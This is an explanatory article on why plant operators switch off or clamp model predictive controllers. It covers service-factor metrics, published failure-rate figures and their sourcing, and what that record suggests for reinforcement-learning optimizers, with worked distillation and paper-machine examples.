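# What the record of operators switching off advanced process control predicts for reinforcement-learning plant optimizers

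## What does an operator switch off when an optimizer is switched off?

Refineries, chemical plants and paper mills run under several layers of automatic control. Basic controllers each hold one flow, temperature or pressure steady. Above them, many plants run advanced process control (APC), software that coordinates many basic controllers. APC is mostly model predictive control (MPC), which uses a model to predict the plant's response and repeatedly computes the best moves within limits. *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) dates the first industrial use of MPC to the mid-1970s and its spread through refining and petrochemicals to the end of the 1980s.

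Operators, who run plant units from the control room, can take over from model predictive control (MPC) software, and they often have. Reinforcement-learning (RL) optimizers, which learn from rewards how to choose control moves, are now entering the same position above the basic controllers. It is hard to judge whether operators will switch them off sooner than MPC without knowing what stops when an optimizer is switched off, what keeps running, and why a plant's records can miss the event.

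### The layers of control on one column

Large continuous plants were first controlled by hand, with one operator for each valve. This soon became impractical, so plants adopted feedback loops. In a feedback loop, a sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a desired value (the setpoint), and a valve or drive moves to reduce the difference. The usual controller is the PID loop, named after the proportional, integral and derivative terms in its formula. A supplier first sold a general-purpose version in 1939. Today a plant's PID loops run in its distributed control system (DCS), the main control computer, which also handles alarms and the operator's screens. *Plant + Control System + Human* (Krebsbach and Musliner, 2003) estimates that one catalytic cracker, the refinery unit that breaks heavy oil into gasoline, has about a thousand readable points and a few hundred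 writable ones.

*Understand Advanced Process Control* (2016), an introduction from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), divides plant control into four layers: field devices (sensors and valves), regulatory control (the PID loops), APC, and production control for the whole site. Strand's *MPC in Statoil*, a 2012 lecture on practice at the Norwegian oil company now called Equinor, gives timescales of seconds for basic control, minutes for MPC, hours for economic optimization, and days or weeks for planning. Skogestad's rule of thumb is that each layer should respond four to ten times more slowly than the one beneath it, so that the lower layer has settled before the upper one moves again. The layers are connected by setpoints, and MPC normally changes the targets of the PID loops rather than moving the valves directly.

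In a distillation column, for example, steam boils a liquid mixture at the bottom, vapour rises through a stack of trays, and light components collect at the top while heavy ones run down. O'Reilly's textbook module *M13.1. Description of Distillation Control* lists five variables to measure on a typical column (pressure, two liquid levels and the compositions of the two products) and five to adjust. If basic loops control the pressure and the levels, two adjustable variables remain for controlling the two compositions.

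Statoil planned to put a column of this kind, a depropaniser, under MPC in January 2004, and the slides *Case Depropaniser* list the controller's variables. The column takes propane off the top and sends heavier hydrocarbons onward from the bottom. The controller has two manipulated variables (MVs), which it can adjust. One is the setpoint for reflux, the condensed top product that flows back into the column and washes heavier components down. The other is the setpoint for the temperature on tray 5, near the bottom. The controlled variables (CVs), which the controller must hold at a target or within limits, are the impurity in the top product, the impurity in the bottom product and the pressure difference across the column. The pressure difference gives warning of flooding, when liquid backs up instead of draining from tray to tray. The analysers lag the thermometers by 20 minutes, so the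 controller uses impurities estimated mainly from temperatures and slowly corrects the estimates with the analyser readings.

Both manipulated variables (MVs) affect both products, so two separate control loops tend to work against each other. Both MVs also run into limits. *MPC in Statoil* (Strand and Sagli, 2003) describes the company's software, in which every MV has a high limit, a low limit and a maximum rate of change, all permanently active. Each controlled variable (CV) has a setpoint, a high limit and a low limit, which people can turn on or off individually. On the depropaniser, the differential pressure has a high limit. If heating runs short, the level in the boiler also gets high and low limits, and the steam pressure becomes a third MV.

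Linear MPC repeats a cycle, typically once a minute. According to ABB's *Model predictive control technology demystified*, the controller estimates the present state of the process, predicts where it will go under various future moves, finds the sequence of moves with the lowest penalty for missed targets and abrupt changes, applies only the first move, and starts again. The predictions for the depropaniser come from three days of tests in which engineers stepped each MV and recorded how the CVs responded. "Linear" means that the model scales these responses in proportion and adds them together, so that twice the reflux change gives twice the effect. The slides acknowledge that this is wrong for purity, because an extra kilogram of reflux per hour has a different effect at 0.1% impurity than at 2%, and the engineers corrected for it with a logarithm. When the controller cannot satisfy every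 limit, it relaxes them in an order that engineers have set in advance. It can also change which MV it uses to control which CV. Control engineer Doug Nicholson told the trade magazine *Control* that when a column is close to flooding, the controller has to use reflux to hold the differential pressure, and it uses the tray temperature to control the purity of the top product instead.

An RL optimizer on the same column could send the same two setpoints. It would choose them with a policy, a rule that turns measurements into moves. Engineers train the policy with a reward, which might rise with the propane sold and fall with the steam used and with every breach of a purity limit. The training can take place in a simulator, on plant records or on the plant itself. In its simplest form, the trained policy computes the next move directly from the current measurements, without MPC's minute-by-minute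 forecast and search. The limits an operator can type into MPC are therefore available in an RL optimizer only if its engineers built them in, either as inputs during training or as a check between the policy and the plant.

Some RL designs sit lower in the control hierarchy. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes methods that use RL to tune PID controllers or that build the PID structure into the policy. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, 2026), a simulation-only study, uses RL to find good settings and an ordinary tuned PID controller to carry them out. "Off" is ambiguous for a design like Gu's, because stopping the learning part would end the search for better settings, but the PID controller would keep applying those already found until someone replaced them.

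The next layer is economic optimization, which sets targets for the layer below. Skogestad defines its task as minimizing the cost of feed and energy minus the value of the products. On the depropaniser, the economic question is how much impurity to tolerate. According to the slides, running both products at their maximum acceptable impurity when steam is short across the site saves 10–15% of the column's steam. Skogestad reports that most plants have no separate software for this layer. People do the job, or engineers build it into the control layer. ISA, the automation engineers' society, lists word of mouth among the ways targets reach the controls.

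Alarms and protection systems are separate from the optimizer. *Control systems*, a guidance page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes three functions. Alarms alert the operator to a deviation. Trips act automatically when the plant leaves its safe limits, for instance by shutting off the heat. Interlocks block hazardous actions by either the operator or the control system. HSE wants trips and interlocks to be sufficiently independent of the control system, so they should work the same whether an optimizer is on or off. This arrangement also explains why plants have accepted MPC on ordinary office-grade computers. Johansen's *Towards Dependable Embedded Model Predictive Control* points out that the lower layers already supply basic control and safety, and that many installations have given only modest attention to the reliability of the MPC software itself.

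When an operator switches off MPC on the depropaniser, the reflux loop and the tray-5 loop keep running, but their setpoints change only when the operator enters new ones. The plant loses the coordination MPC provided, which continually traded one purity against the other and steadily pushed the unit towards the most profitable limit. Krebsbach and Musliner, who spent more than a week observing operations at refineries, noted that APC drives a unit to the extremes of its permitted range, so that an operator who takes over in an upset may start with very little margin.

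The fallback, the simpler control that takes over, is not always right either. In one incident that Krebsbach and Musliner studied, a catalytic cracker lost half its combustion air. The temperature fell, and the basic temperature loop responded by adding hot catalyst, which was the wrong move. The official procedure was for operators to enter an abnormally low temperature setpoint to keep the loop from doing harm.

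### Ways of taking an optimizer out of action

Disengagement is anything people do to stop an optimizer from acting, most visibly switching it off. Switch-offs that last minutes or a few hours often coincide with a disturbance. In *Switching off*, the APC consultant Boder compares them to a driver turning off cruise control in a traffic jam. Sometimes the trigger is smaller. Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues warn in *Model Predictive Control in Industry* that an operator may turn MPC off each time it makes a move he or she doesn't understand, and may then leave it off for the rest of the shift.

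If a controller stays off for weeks or months, longer than any single disturbance lasts, either it no longer works well enough or nobody has taken on the job of restoring it. The controller's size also plays a part. Boder finds that operators who have a problem with one part of a large controller tend to switch off the whole controller and do not always isolate the fault.

Clamping is less visible than switching the controller off. The operator leaves the controller on but narrows a variable's limits until the controller can hardly move it. Suppose the depropaniser's engineers allowed reflux between 30 and 50 tonnes an hour, and after a bad night an operator narrows the range to between 39 and 41. The controller still computes a move every minute, but the operator has in effect chosen a reflux of 40. Boder once examined an optimizer spanning several controllers on a catalytic cracker, which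 the operators had switched off and left off for quite a while. He found that they had gradually clamped most of the manipulated variables and many of the controlled variables, leaving nothing to optimize. He calls this the most common problem he has seen with multivariable controllers.

How much clamping a plant sees depends partly on which limits its operators can change. According to Boder, most plants let operators change limits freely, while a few lock most of the limits and leave the operator little beyond the on/off switch. Locking prevents clamping and makes dissatisfaction visible, because an operator who dislikes the controller has to switch it off, and the engineers then have to deal with the cause. Boder objects that locking leaves good operators less room to use their own judgement. When one plant records more switch-offs than another, the reason may simply be that its limits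 are locked.

Operators can also drop single variables from the controller. If the depropaniser's operator takes away reflux, the controller has only one variable left to adjust for two purities, so one of them will drift. If the operator drops the top impurity instead, the controller may still move the reflux, but it no longer controls the propane's purity. Forbes and colleagues point out that in a large controller such a change can cause unexpected moves elsewhere, because the software re-optimizes with the remaining variables. These moves may look wrong even when they are correct. Statoil's engineers dealt with this by sorting variables into as many as eight groups and marking some as critical. Losing a critical variable suspends its whole group, which may be more than the operator meant to switch off.

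All of these assume closed loop, where the optimizer's moves go straight to the plant. In advisory mode the optimizer only recommends moves and an operator decides whether to enter them, so the operator can disengage it by doing nothing. Strand's account of a profit optimizer for Statoil's catalytic cracker at Mongstad shows how much the mode can matter. The first version, about fifteen years before his lecture, never ran in closed loop, mainly because of problems with prices and model errors. Its successor ran in advisory mode from December 2011 to April 2012 and then went into closed loop.

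An automatic fallback looks the same on a trend chart as an operator switching the controller off, but no operator decides on it. Where MPC runs on a separate computer, it often sends a "heartbeat" signal to show that it is still running, and the DCS can act when the signal stops. *PID Function Block*, a manufacturer's troubleshooting table on ManualsOnline, covers the case where the supervising computer fails to write a good value in time. The loop switches to automatic and runs as an ordinary PID loop if the computer was supplying a setpoint, or switches to manual if the computer was driving the output directly. A failed calculation can have a similar result. The software company MathWorks documents a status signal that engineers can use to switch to a backup when the MPC solver finds no answer.

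A loop can switch to manual without anyone noticing. *A complex DCS quandary*, in Control, describes a busy start-up in which a temperature reading went off the scale and a basic loop went to manual by itself. The loop held its last output, which supplied enough fuel to keep the temperature rising, and no one noticed. An analyst who took every "off" in a plant's history as a sign that operators distrusted the controller would wrongly include events like this one.

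### Hours on and effective use

The usual measure of whether a plant uses its controller is the service factor:

service factor = hours switched on ÷ hours available

A controller that was on for 7,200 of 8,000 available hours has a service factor of 90%. Now suppose that during those hours operators had clamped or dropped seven of its ten MVs, so that only three were free to move. A rough measure of effective use multiplies the two shares:

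effective use = service factor × share of MVs free to move = 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.27

By this reckoning the controller did about 27% of what it could have done, while the monthly report showed 90%. Steve Obermann, in Valmet's *Measuring multivariable controller performance*, compares using time in service to judging an employee by how long the office light is on. He would still track it, since a low value usually indicates trouble. Allan Kern, in Control Engineering's *Understanding the critical role of metrics for advanced process controls*, also says that controllers commonly stay on in a badly degraded state. Kern invented a competing model-free method, so he has a reason to emphasize the failings of model-based control, but Obermann and Boder support him on this point.

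The formula also leaves the choice of denominator open. A company that divided by all 8,760 hours in a year, including downtime, would report 82% for the same controller. Plants can also use the term "service factor" for quite different measures. *Performance Monitoring Of Advanced Process Control Systems* (Carlos and Prabhu, 2012) is a patent application from Air Liquide, the industrial gas company. Its claim, as reproduced by the patent firm RPX, bases the service factor on the share of available variables that the controller is currently manipulating. The controller in the example would score 30% on that definition whenever it was on.

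Effective use counts all MVs equally, even though one reflux setpoint may matter more than five minor flows. It also requires someone to decide which MVs are free. An MV may be at its limit because an operator clamped it or because that limit is the most profitable place to run, and Obermann warns that the meaning of time at a limit varies between variables. He suggests counting how often operators change limits or turn variables on and off, then checking how much operating range the changes left. Kern prefers to track how much the MVs move, arguing that too many other things affect the CVs.

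Total hours off also don't show how often the system was switched off. The 800 hours in the example could be a single outage of 33 days, which would suggest a broken model or an absent engineer, or 1,600 takeovers of half an hour each, which would suggest operators who don't trust the system at night. To distinguish these cases, a plant needs a log of when each change happened and whether a person or the system made it. For an optimizer in advisory mode, the plant also needs to record what the optimizer advised and what the operators did, because it can run for every available hour and score 100% while the operators enter none of its recommendations.

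## How often, how soon and why have operators switched off model predictive control?

The widely quoted figures on the use of model predictive control (MPC) are averages of running time or estimates of how many projects failed, and none comes from a log of individual switch-offs. Most come from companies that sell control software, monitoring or consulting. In two surveys from around 2002, controllers ran about four-fifths of the time. Practitioners estimate that controllers nobody maintains lose most of their use within two or three years. How often controllers stopped because an operator switched them off is unknown.

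### Running time

The two best-known figures for the average uptime of advanced process control (APC) are 86%, from a Shell survey, and 77%, from a study of ethylene plants by the benchmarking firm Solomon. Both appear in *Best practices improve control system performance*, a 2006 *Oil & Gas Journal* article by David Shook of Matrikon, a company that sold software for monitoring controllers. Shook credits both figures to a 2002 article by den Bakker, Seppala and Snoeren in *Petroleum Technology Quarterly*, but he does not define uptime or say how many controllers were studied.

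If uptime means the service factor (hours on divided by hours available), a controller available for 8,000 hours a year would have been off for 1,120 hours (about 47 days) at the Shell average and 1,840 hours (about 77 days) at the ethylene average. The averages don't show how the off time was spread across controllers. Shell's 86% could mean that every controller was off for about one hour in seven, or that about one controller in seven never ran and the rest always ran.

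Suppliers hoped controllers would stay on more of the time. William Canney of AspenTech, which sells MPC, wrote in a 2003 *Oil & Gas Journal* article, *The future of advanced process control promises more benefits and sustained value*, that early practitioners aimed to keep controllers in service 70–80% of the time, and that the expectation had since risen to nearly 100%. He also predicted that plants would stop turning controllers off when their strategy or operating conditions changed.

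The newest figure does not support his claim. McKinsey's *Using AI to accelerate process optimization* (2024) draws on the consulting firm's assessments of process plants in several regions. Only 34% of the plants had APC on their crucial units, and use of those systems was 63%. McKinsey does not give the number of plants or define use. The difference between 63% and the earlier 77% or 86% is weak evidence that operators have become less willing to leave controllers on, because the mix of plants was probably different. McKinsey's examples of critical measurements are density and mill power, which suggests that the sample included mines and mineral processors.

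Better data probably exist but are private. Solomon's *PCS Study Value and Participation Grow with Client and Partner Feedback* describes a wider benchmarking study of process control, which began in 2016 with 17 sites of one refining and chemicals company. The study covers APC, but Solomon has published only potential savings from the 2021 edition, not running times.

### Failure rates and lifespans

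A controller can also lose value while it stays on. Shook writes that MPC and real-time optimization commonly deliver only half their original value within three years, and that within five years a plant often starts a new project that closely resembles the first. He cites a 2003 conference paper by Treiber, Sattelmaier and Starling. This loss is measured in benefits, not hours of use, so it could occur even at a plant with a perfect service factor.

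Shook also groups MPC applications by outcome. He says a quarter fail within months of commissioning, and another 40%, which have inadequate support and no monitoring, fail within about three years. A further 25% have good support but no monitoring, and continue to deliver benefits at a reduced level. The remaining 10% have adequate support and online monitoring, and their benefits increase. Shook gives no source or sample for these percentages and doesn't define failure. His company also sold online monitoring products, which only the improving group uses.

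These percentages are probably the source of a figure that circulates today. *Plan ahead for APC maintenance* (Control Global, 2020), by the engineers Stephen Mayo, Russell Rhinehart and Sundararajan Madihally, states that about 65% of projects end up switched off in the second and third years at companies that don't regularly maintain their APC models. It cites Shook's article, a private communication and a 2008 report from the consultancy ARC. Shook's 25% and 40% add up to exactly 65%. If the number came from him, its meaning has changed. Shook wrote that the applications "fail", which need not mean that anyone switched them off. He also put the failure of a quarter of all applications in the first months, well before year two, and his percentages were shares of all applications, maintained or not.

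The same three engineers, Mayo, Rhinehart and Madihally, give a slightly different figure in *APC maintenance scheduling*, also from 2020. They report that after 18 to 24 months more than half of APC installations either perform no better than the plant did before or are gone, and they credit the figure to "several articles". The two outcomes differ for an operator, because a controller that achieves nothing may still be on. Mayo's doctoral dissertation, *Advanced process control maintenance capital project management and continuous improvement*, gives a reported lifespan of 18 to 48 months for an APC project, compared with 20 to 30 years for the process unit it controls.

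The consultant Allan Kern similarly writes in *Advanced process control* (2019) that engineers first expected the models to last indefinitely, then five years, then two. Several estimates are now about two years, but they are not independent, because Mayo and his co-authors cite Shook, and Kern's later article on metrics in Control Engineering cites Mayo and his co-authors.

The most dramatic figure in circulation, McKinsey's "fewer than 10 percent", goes back to November 2020. *The potential of advanced process controls in energy and materials* claimed that "in some cases" less than 10% of installed APCs are "activated or optimized", but it named no company, industry or sample. In September 2023, McKinsey's *AI*, an article on industrial processing plants, said that in some cases less than 10% "remain active and maintained". The later claim is much weaker. The 2020 wording means that more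 than 90% of controllers were neither on nor tuned, whereas the 2023 wording would include in that 90% a controller that ran every hour of the year if nobody maintained it.

Suppliers repeat the figure anyway. Mipac's *Advanced Process Control failure in Mineral Processing* says the figure applies to some companies, but uses it to answer the question of what percentage of installed systems are running, and treats it as a sign of an industry-wide pattern. McKinsey's own 63% from 2024 would be a better answer to that question.

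### Why the figures seem to conflict

If 65 of a company's 100 controllers were permanently off, its average uptime could not exceed 35%. The 86% average and the 65% failure rate therefore cannot both describe the same controllers measured in the same way.

Part of the gap is probably real. Shell and the large ethylene producers had specialists to maintain their controllers, whereas Mayo and his co-authors described plants that skip maintenance. The way companies count may explain more of it. Suppose a company installs 100 controllers, abandons 40 and takes those off its list. If the other 60 run 86% of the time, the company can truthfully report 86%, although the average across all 100 is 52%. Clamping adds to the gap, because a clamped controller may count as a failure in Shook's figures and as running in a survey of uptime.

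The two averages from 2002 are old and second-hand, but they deserve the most weight because named organisations measured them. The failure rates are better treated as experienced engineers' impressions. They consistently indicate that decay is common and usually takes a few years at most, but they can't support a precise comparison with a newer kind of optimizer. None of them separates controllers that operators switched off from those that engineers retired or that stopped after a computer failure.

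### The cracker whose limits had closed in

The catalytic cracker that Boder examined shows how hard it can be to identify a single reason why operators switched an optimizer off. The optimizer sat above controllers for the reactor, the regenerator (which burns carbon off the catalyst), the debutaniser and several other columns that separate the lighter products. Nearly all of these controllers had no room left to adjust the process. Operators had clamped the limits on most of the manipulated variables (MVs), which were flows, temperatures and pressures, and on many of the controlled variables (CVs), which on such units can include product analyses and valve positions.

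An optimizer can only improve profit with whatever freedom is left over after the controller has kept the plant within its limits. As a rough count:

freedom to optimize = MVs free to move − CVs held at a limit

Suppose a unit has 20 MVs and is holding 8 CVs at their limits. That leaves 12 degrees of freedom for saving energy or making more of the valuable product. If operators clamp 12 MVs over a couple of years, no degrees of freedom remain. If they then clamp a thirteenth, the controller has only 7 free MVs and can no longer hold all 8 CVs at their limits. To an operator who doesn't know about the earlier clamps, the controller seems to have started malfunctioning.

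Boder remarks that operators sometimes cause the fault themselves without realising it, but he does not report why these operators tightened each limit. In *Monitoring, best practices maintain APC applications* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2008), Rohit Patwardhan and Blaine McIntyre, also of Matrikon, suggest that operators may tighten limits because the controller performs badly or because they lack training. Either could explain what happened at the cracker. The service factor would not have helped identify the reason, because it would have placed the failure on the day of the switch-off, long after the optimizer could no longer do anything.

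### Causes, and which of them an explanation would remove

The most systematic list of causes comes from a company that runs the plants, the Brazilian petrochemical producer Braskem. In *Why Some APC Applications Lose Performance Over Time* (2013), Moreira, Neumann and Oliveira examine why service factors decline, drawing on their experience supporting several vendors' controllers on 11 polymerization lines at seven sites. They sort the problems into monitoring, performance, design, equipment, people and management.

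The lists for people and management are by far the longest. Some operators lacked training, did not trust the system or had no one to call for help. Some controllers required too much judgement from the operator. On the management side, corrections took too long, staff who understood the controllers left, and hardly anyone could see the benefits. Other problems were specific to polymer plants, which switch between product grades. Some controllers had no provision for these transitions or needed new models for each new recipe. The paper lists causes without counting how often each occurred, so the length of a list doesn't show how many hours controllers were off for each cause.

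The table below combines the causes listed by Braskem, Boder and the two Matrikon articles. None of these sources sorts causes by whether explaining the controller's moves would remove them, so the last column is an inference from how each cause works.

| Cause | How it leads to disengagement | Reported by | Would explaining the moves remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model drift | The process changes and the controller over- or under-corrects | Boder; Moreira and colleagues; Shook | No |
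| Missing constraints | The controller pushes past a limit that operators watch but engineers left out | Boder | Rarely; an engineer has to add the limit |
| Instruments and basic loops | Bad measurements or sticking valves produce bad control | Moreira and colleagues; Shook | No |
| Controller size | Operators can't isolate a fault, so they switch everything off | Boder | Partly; it could point to the faulty part |
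| Training | Operators don't know how to run the controller or set its limits | Boder; Moreira and colleagues | Partly; they also need practice |
| Staffing and maintenance | Nobody retunes, repairs or restarts the controller | Moreira and colleagues; Shook | No |
| Preference for manual control | Operators would rather run the unit themselves | Boder | Mostly no |
| Moves not understood | A correct move looks wrong | Shook; Patwardhan and McIntyre | Yes |

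Model drift is the cause that Mayo and his co-authors put forward as a primary one, and it does its damage through simple arithmetic. Suppose the model assumes that one extra tonne of reflux an hour lowers an impurity by an amount *m*, while the true effect has become *p*. A controller that tries to remove an error *e* in a single step will move the reflux by *e/m*, which leaves:

remaining error = *e* × (1 − *p/m*)

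With an accurate model, the correction removes the whole error. If the move's true effect has fallen to half what the model predicts, half the error remains and the controller looks sluggish. If the effect has doubled, the correction leaves an equally large error in the opposite direction, and the next correction swings it back. Real MPC moves more cautiously, and Boder notes that commercial controllers tolerate a certain amount of model error. Beyond that amount, the operator sees a column that cycles or never quite reaches its target. Even if the operator were told, accurately, that the model had predicted each move would work, the operator would still be right to switch the controller off.

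According to Shook, the true effect can shift because of something as ordinary as deposits building up in a heat exchanger, or because the market changes. He describes a controller that engineers tuned while the plant was selling everything it could make. When demand falls, the aim changes from maximum output to minimum cost, so different limits become active and the controller has to rely on combinations of variables that nobody tested during commissioning. Researchers are still working on the problem. *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers* (2026) proposes measuring how far a controller has drifted from acceptable performance, adjusting it quickly if it has drifted too far, and rebuilding the model only if the adjustment fails.

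Instruments cause trouble in a similar way. MPC relies on the basic loops to carry out its moves. In *Embedded APC tools reduce costs of the technology*, Sharpe and Rezabek list faulty valves, poor tuning and loops left in manual among the reasons APC deteriorates. Shook cites studies in which 40–80% of a plant's basic controls had room for significant improvement. Many controllers also depend on soft sensors, calculations that estimate a product's quality from temperatures and other quick measurements. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (2022) reports a 2010 survey of Japanese industry in which maintenance was the most pressing problem with soft sensors, ahead of accuracy.

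It can be easy to blame operators' attitudes for problems caused by faulty instruments. At a large North American pulp and paper mill that McKinsey describes, most operators had little faith in the critical controllers and ran the mill by hand. A review found that their distrust was largely justified, because several controllers had never been set up properly and critical sensors had never been calibrated, which made some of the controllers useless. McKinsey reports that throughput rose 15% after a 12-week programme, but the programme combined calibration, operator education, new targets and management pressure to use the controllers, so the effect of each is unknown.

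A missing constraint is harder to classify. An operator may know that a certain pump starts to vibrate above some flow, while the controller has no such limit and keeps raising the flow. The remedy is to add the limit. Boder recommends that designers ask several shift operators, before building a controller, which variables they move, which limits they watch and how they relieve them. But he also allows for cases in which the controller has found a legitimate combination of moves that the operators merely dislike. An explanation of the moves could settle those cases. It could also help with the pump by showing that the calculation left out vibration, though an engineer would still have to add the limit.

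Other faults are harder to find in a large controller. Patwardhan and McIntyre show a controller for a crude-oil column with 40 MVs and 94 CVs, or 3,760 possible pairs of cause and effect. Only some pairs have a model, but an operator who sees an odd move has to work out which of these produced it. Shook reports that engineers can need days or even weeks to diagnose a large MPC application. An operator on shift has minutes, so switching off the whole controller is often the practical choice.

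Whether anyone does the diagnosis depends on staffing. Dhaliwal, in *Making APC Work*, finds that the engineers responsible for APC often also handle alarms, PID tuning and general troubleshooting, and that APC takes up 15–20% of their workload. In a 40-hour week that is six to eight hours, perhaps for several controllers. Attention is high during a new project and falls once the controller is running, partly because managers believe that it runs itself. Weak maintenance can give APC a bad reputation. Dhaliwal has often heard that operators can do a better job, and he finds such opinions hard to change. Shook considers organizational causes like these more important than the technical ones.

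Operators who haven't been trained on a controller may switch it off even when it works well. Boder has visited sites where an operator returning from a long break, or an outside operator covering the panel, had never seen the controller, and he thinks it quite reasonable for them to switch it off. If one crew in four has missed the training and switches the controller off for all its shifts, while the other three always leave it on, the service factor drops to 75%, close to Solomon's ethylene average.

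Some operators like running the unit by hand, changing setpoints and watching the response. Boder finds that it usually helps to show them that the controller makes their work easier, which persuades them of its benefits more than it explains its moves. According to *Reliability Monitoring for Advanced Process Control Implementations* (2013), a conference abstract that promotes remote monitoring by vendors, operators sometimes return to their old routines within months of the vendor's departure. Operators may also switch off the controller after an incident it did not cause.

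Operators may also switch off a controller whose moves are correct but look wrong. Shook writes that operators will quickly adjust or shut off a controller that pushes against limits they find illogical or don't understand. Patwardhan and McIntyre list the inability to explain APC behaviour in real time as one of ten main reasons for decline, alongside staffing, training and process changes. They add that operators want a live display of what the controller is doing and why. Both articles draw on experience with clients, and neither reports how often this happened. Practitioners therefore recognise unexplained moves as a cause of MPC disengagement, but nothing in the record shows that they are the main one. Most of the other causes would affect any optimizer that depends on the same sensors, valves and engineers.

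### Why controllers stay off

Braskem's list includes operators' reluctance to turn a controller back on when they don't know why it was off. Moreira and colleagues also list operators not knowing when they may restart it, and people fixing a fault without reporting the repair.

An analyser might fail at ten on a Friday night, leading the operator to switch the controller off. A technician might then repair the analyser within two hours without telling anyone in the control room. The next crew would find the controller off, with no note. Switching it on would mean taking responsibility for a risk they can't assess, while leaving it off would have no consequences they'd notice. If it stayed off until an engineer arrived at eight on Monday morning, it would have been off for 58 hours, at least 56 of them after the repair.

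This matters for reading any service factor, because the hours off are a product of two things:

hours off = number of switch-offs × average time until restart

A controller at Shell's average was off for 1,120 of the 8,000 hours available in a year. Nineteen weekends like this one would account for nearly all of that time, but the total could also come from 560 switch-offs of two hours each. A plant whose controller is off for whole weekends mainly needs better handover notes, while one with frequent short switch-offs needs a better controller. The Saturday crew needed to know what had happened to the analyser, and an explanation of the controller's moves would not have helped them.

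If nobody intervenes, a temporary switch-off can become permanent. The 2013 abstract describes engineers who get tied up with other work and stop checking, until no one at the plant remembers the advanced controls. Control Global's *RTO pulls profit from polyethylene* describes how the petrochemical company SECCO guards against this. SECCO's operators turn APC off if they see any trouble, and the company accepts that their experience takes priority over the controller. But each APC engineer looks after only three process units and checks the key variables, including whether the controller is on, at least three times a week. When something is wrong, the engineer traces it to a valve, an instrument or the controller, then logs the problem and follows it until someone corrects it.

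## Do operators switch a controller off because they cannot explain its moves?

The argument that operators will switch off reinforcement-learning (RL) optimizers sooner than model predictive control (MPC) assumes that operators switch MPC off when they can't explain its moves. Many engineers believe this, and it is plausible, but researchers do not seem to have published an experiment in which they explained a controller's moves to some operators and not to others, then counted how often each group switched it off. The evidence consists of engineers' experience, a few weeks of observation in control rooms, and research on displays.

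### Where the claim comes from

Forbes and colleagues made the claim most clearly in 2015, when they warned that puzzled operators may switch MPC off, possibly for the rest of the shift. They were well placed to judge, since Forbes worked for Honeywell, which sells MPC, and two of his co-authors worked for the oil company Saudi Aramco, which had more than 100 MPC controllers at 20 facilities. Still, the warning is practitioners' judgment, as they report no count of switch-offs and no survey of operators. They were also describing only operators who lose confidence because engineers left faults uncorrected during commissioning. They thought such operators might instead leave everything to the controller and blame it for every problem in the plant.

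Later papers state the point more firmly. Ranjan and Kaisare, in *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control*, credit Forbes and his co-authors with describing situations in which operators "preferred to switch off the MPC", although that 2015 paper says only that operators may do so. *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2025), a review, repeats the claim for drug production and cites four earlier works. Siang and O'Connor (2025), in *Explainable LP-MPC*, write that operators may switch off the entire controller if nobody can tell them, for example, why it is cutting the feed rate. Siang works at a refinery, so this is further testimony from practice. But there are fewer independent sources than papers, since Patwardhan, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, had already listed unexplained behaviour among his reasons for decline in 2008.

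### Why a correct move can look wrong

To illustrate the problem, Forbes and his co-authors describe a paper machine, which dries a wet sheet with steam. The controller adjusts the steam pressure in dryer sections 4 and 5 to control the sheet's moisture at the size press, which treats the paper's surface, and at the reel, where the machine winds up the finished paper. A disturbance then makes the paper too wet at both points.

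With two separate loops, section 4 brings the size-press moisture back to its setpoint, but section 5 reaches its steam limit and the paper at the reel stays too wet. MPC dries the paper more in section 4 to lower the moisture at the reel, which leaves the paper at the size press slightly too dry. An operator used to single loops may think the controller has overreacted.

Some invented numbers show why the move is correct. Let *y1* and *y2* be the moisture errors at the size press and the reel, in percentage points above setpoint, and let *u1* and *u2* be the extra steam in sections 4 and 5:

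*y1* = 2 − *u1*

*y2* = 2 − 0.5*u1* − *u2*, where *u2* cannot exceed 0.5

Extra steam in section 4 dries the paper at both the size press and the reel, but half as much at the reel. The first loop sets *u1* to 2, which removes the size-press error. The second loop would then need *u2* = 1 but is limited to 0.5, so the error settles at 0 at the size press and 0.5 at the reel.

MPC looks for the smallest sum of squared errors. With *u2* at its limit, the sum is:

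*J* = (2 − *u1*)² + (1.5 − 0.5*u1*)²

The slope of *J* is 2.5*u1* − 5.5, which is zero at *u1* = 2.2. The errors are then −0.2 at the size press and 0.4 at the reel, and the sum of their squares is 0.20 instead of 0.25. Overshooting at the size press lowers the sum because the small error there adds only 0.04 when squared, while the squared error at the reel falls by 0.09.

The best *u1* depends on how much weight the engineers give each error. If they count the squared reel error four times, the best *u1* rises to 2.5 and the errors become −0.5 and 0.25. An operator could follow this calculation and still object, perhaps because paper that dry causes trouble at the size press. An explanation would show that the controller has not malfunctioned, but the operator and the engineers would still disagree about the weights.

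Operators' own earlier actions can make a move even harder to understand. Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues, in *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers*, describe how people clamp a variable because of a faulty instrument or unusual conditions, wait days or weeks for the plant to return to normal, and then forget to release it. The controller has one less variable to work with and may turn to one that operators would rather leave alone, such as the feed rate. A clamp can even reverse the direction of a move. Suppose that someone on the paper machine lowered the limit on *u2* from 0.5 to 0 last month and forgot about it:

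| Control | Limit on *u2* | *u1* | Size-press error | Reel error | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate loops | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| MPC | 0.5 | 2.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Separate loops | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| MPC | 0 | 2.4 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

Because of the forgotten clamp, the controller appears to overreact twice as much at the size press. It is still making the best move the clamp allows, and the useful explanation would be that someone should restore the original limit.

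MPC can also seem to act for no reason because it acts early. *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) gives the example of a greenhouse at 22°C with an upper limit of 25°C. Strong sun is forecast, and the controller predicts 28°C three steps ahead, so it starts cooling now. Someone looking only at the present temperature would see no need for cooling.

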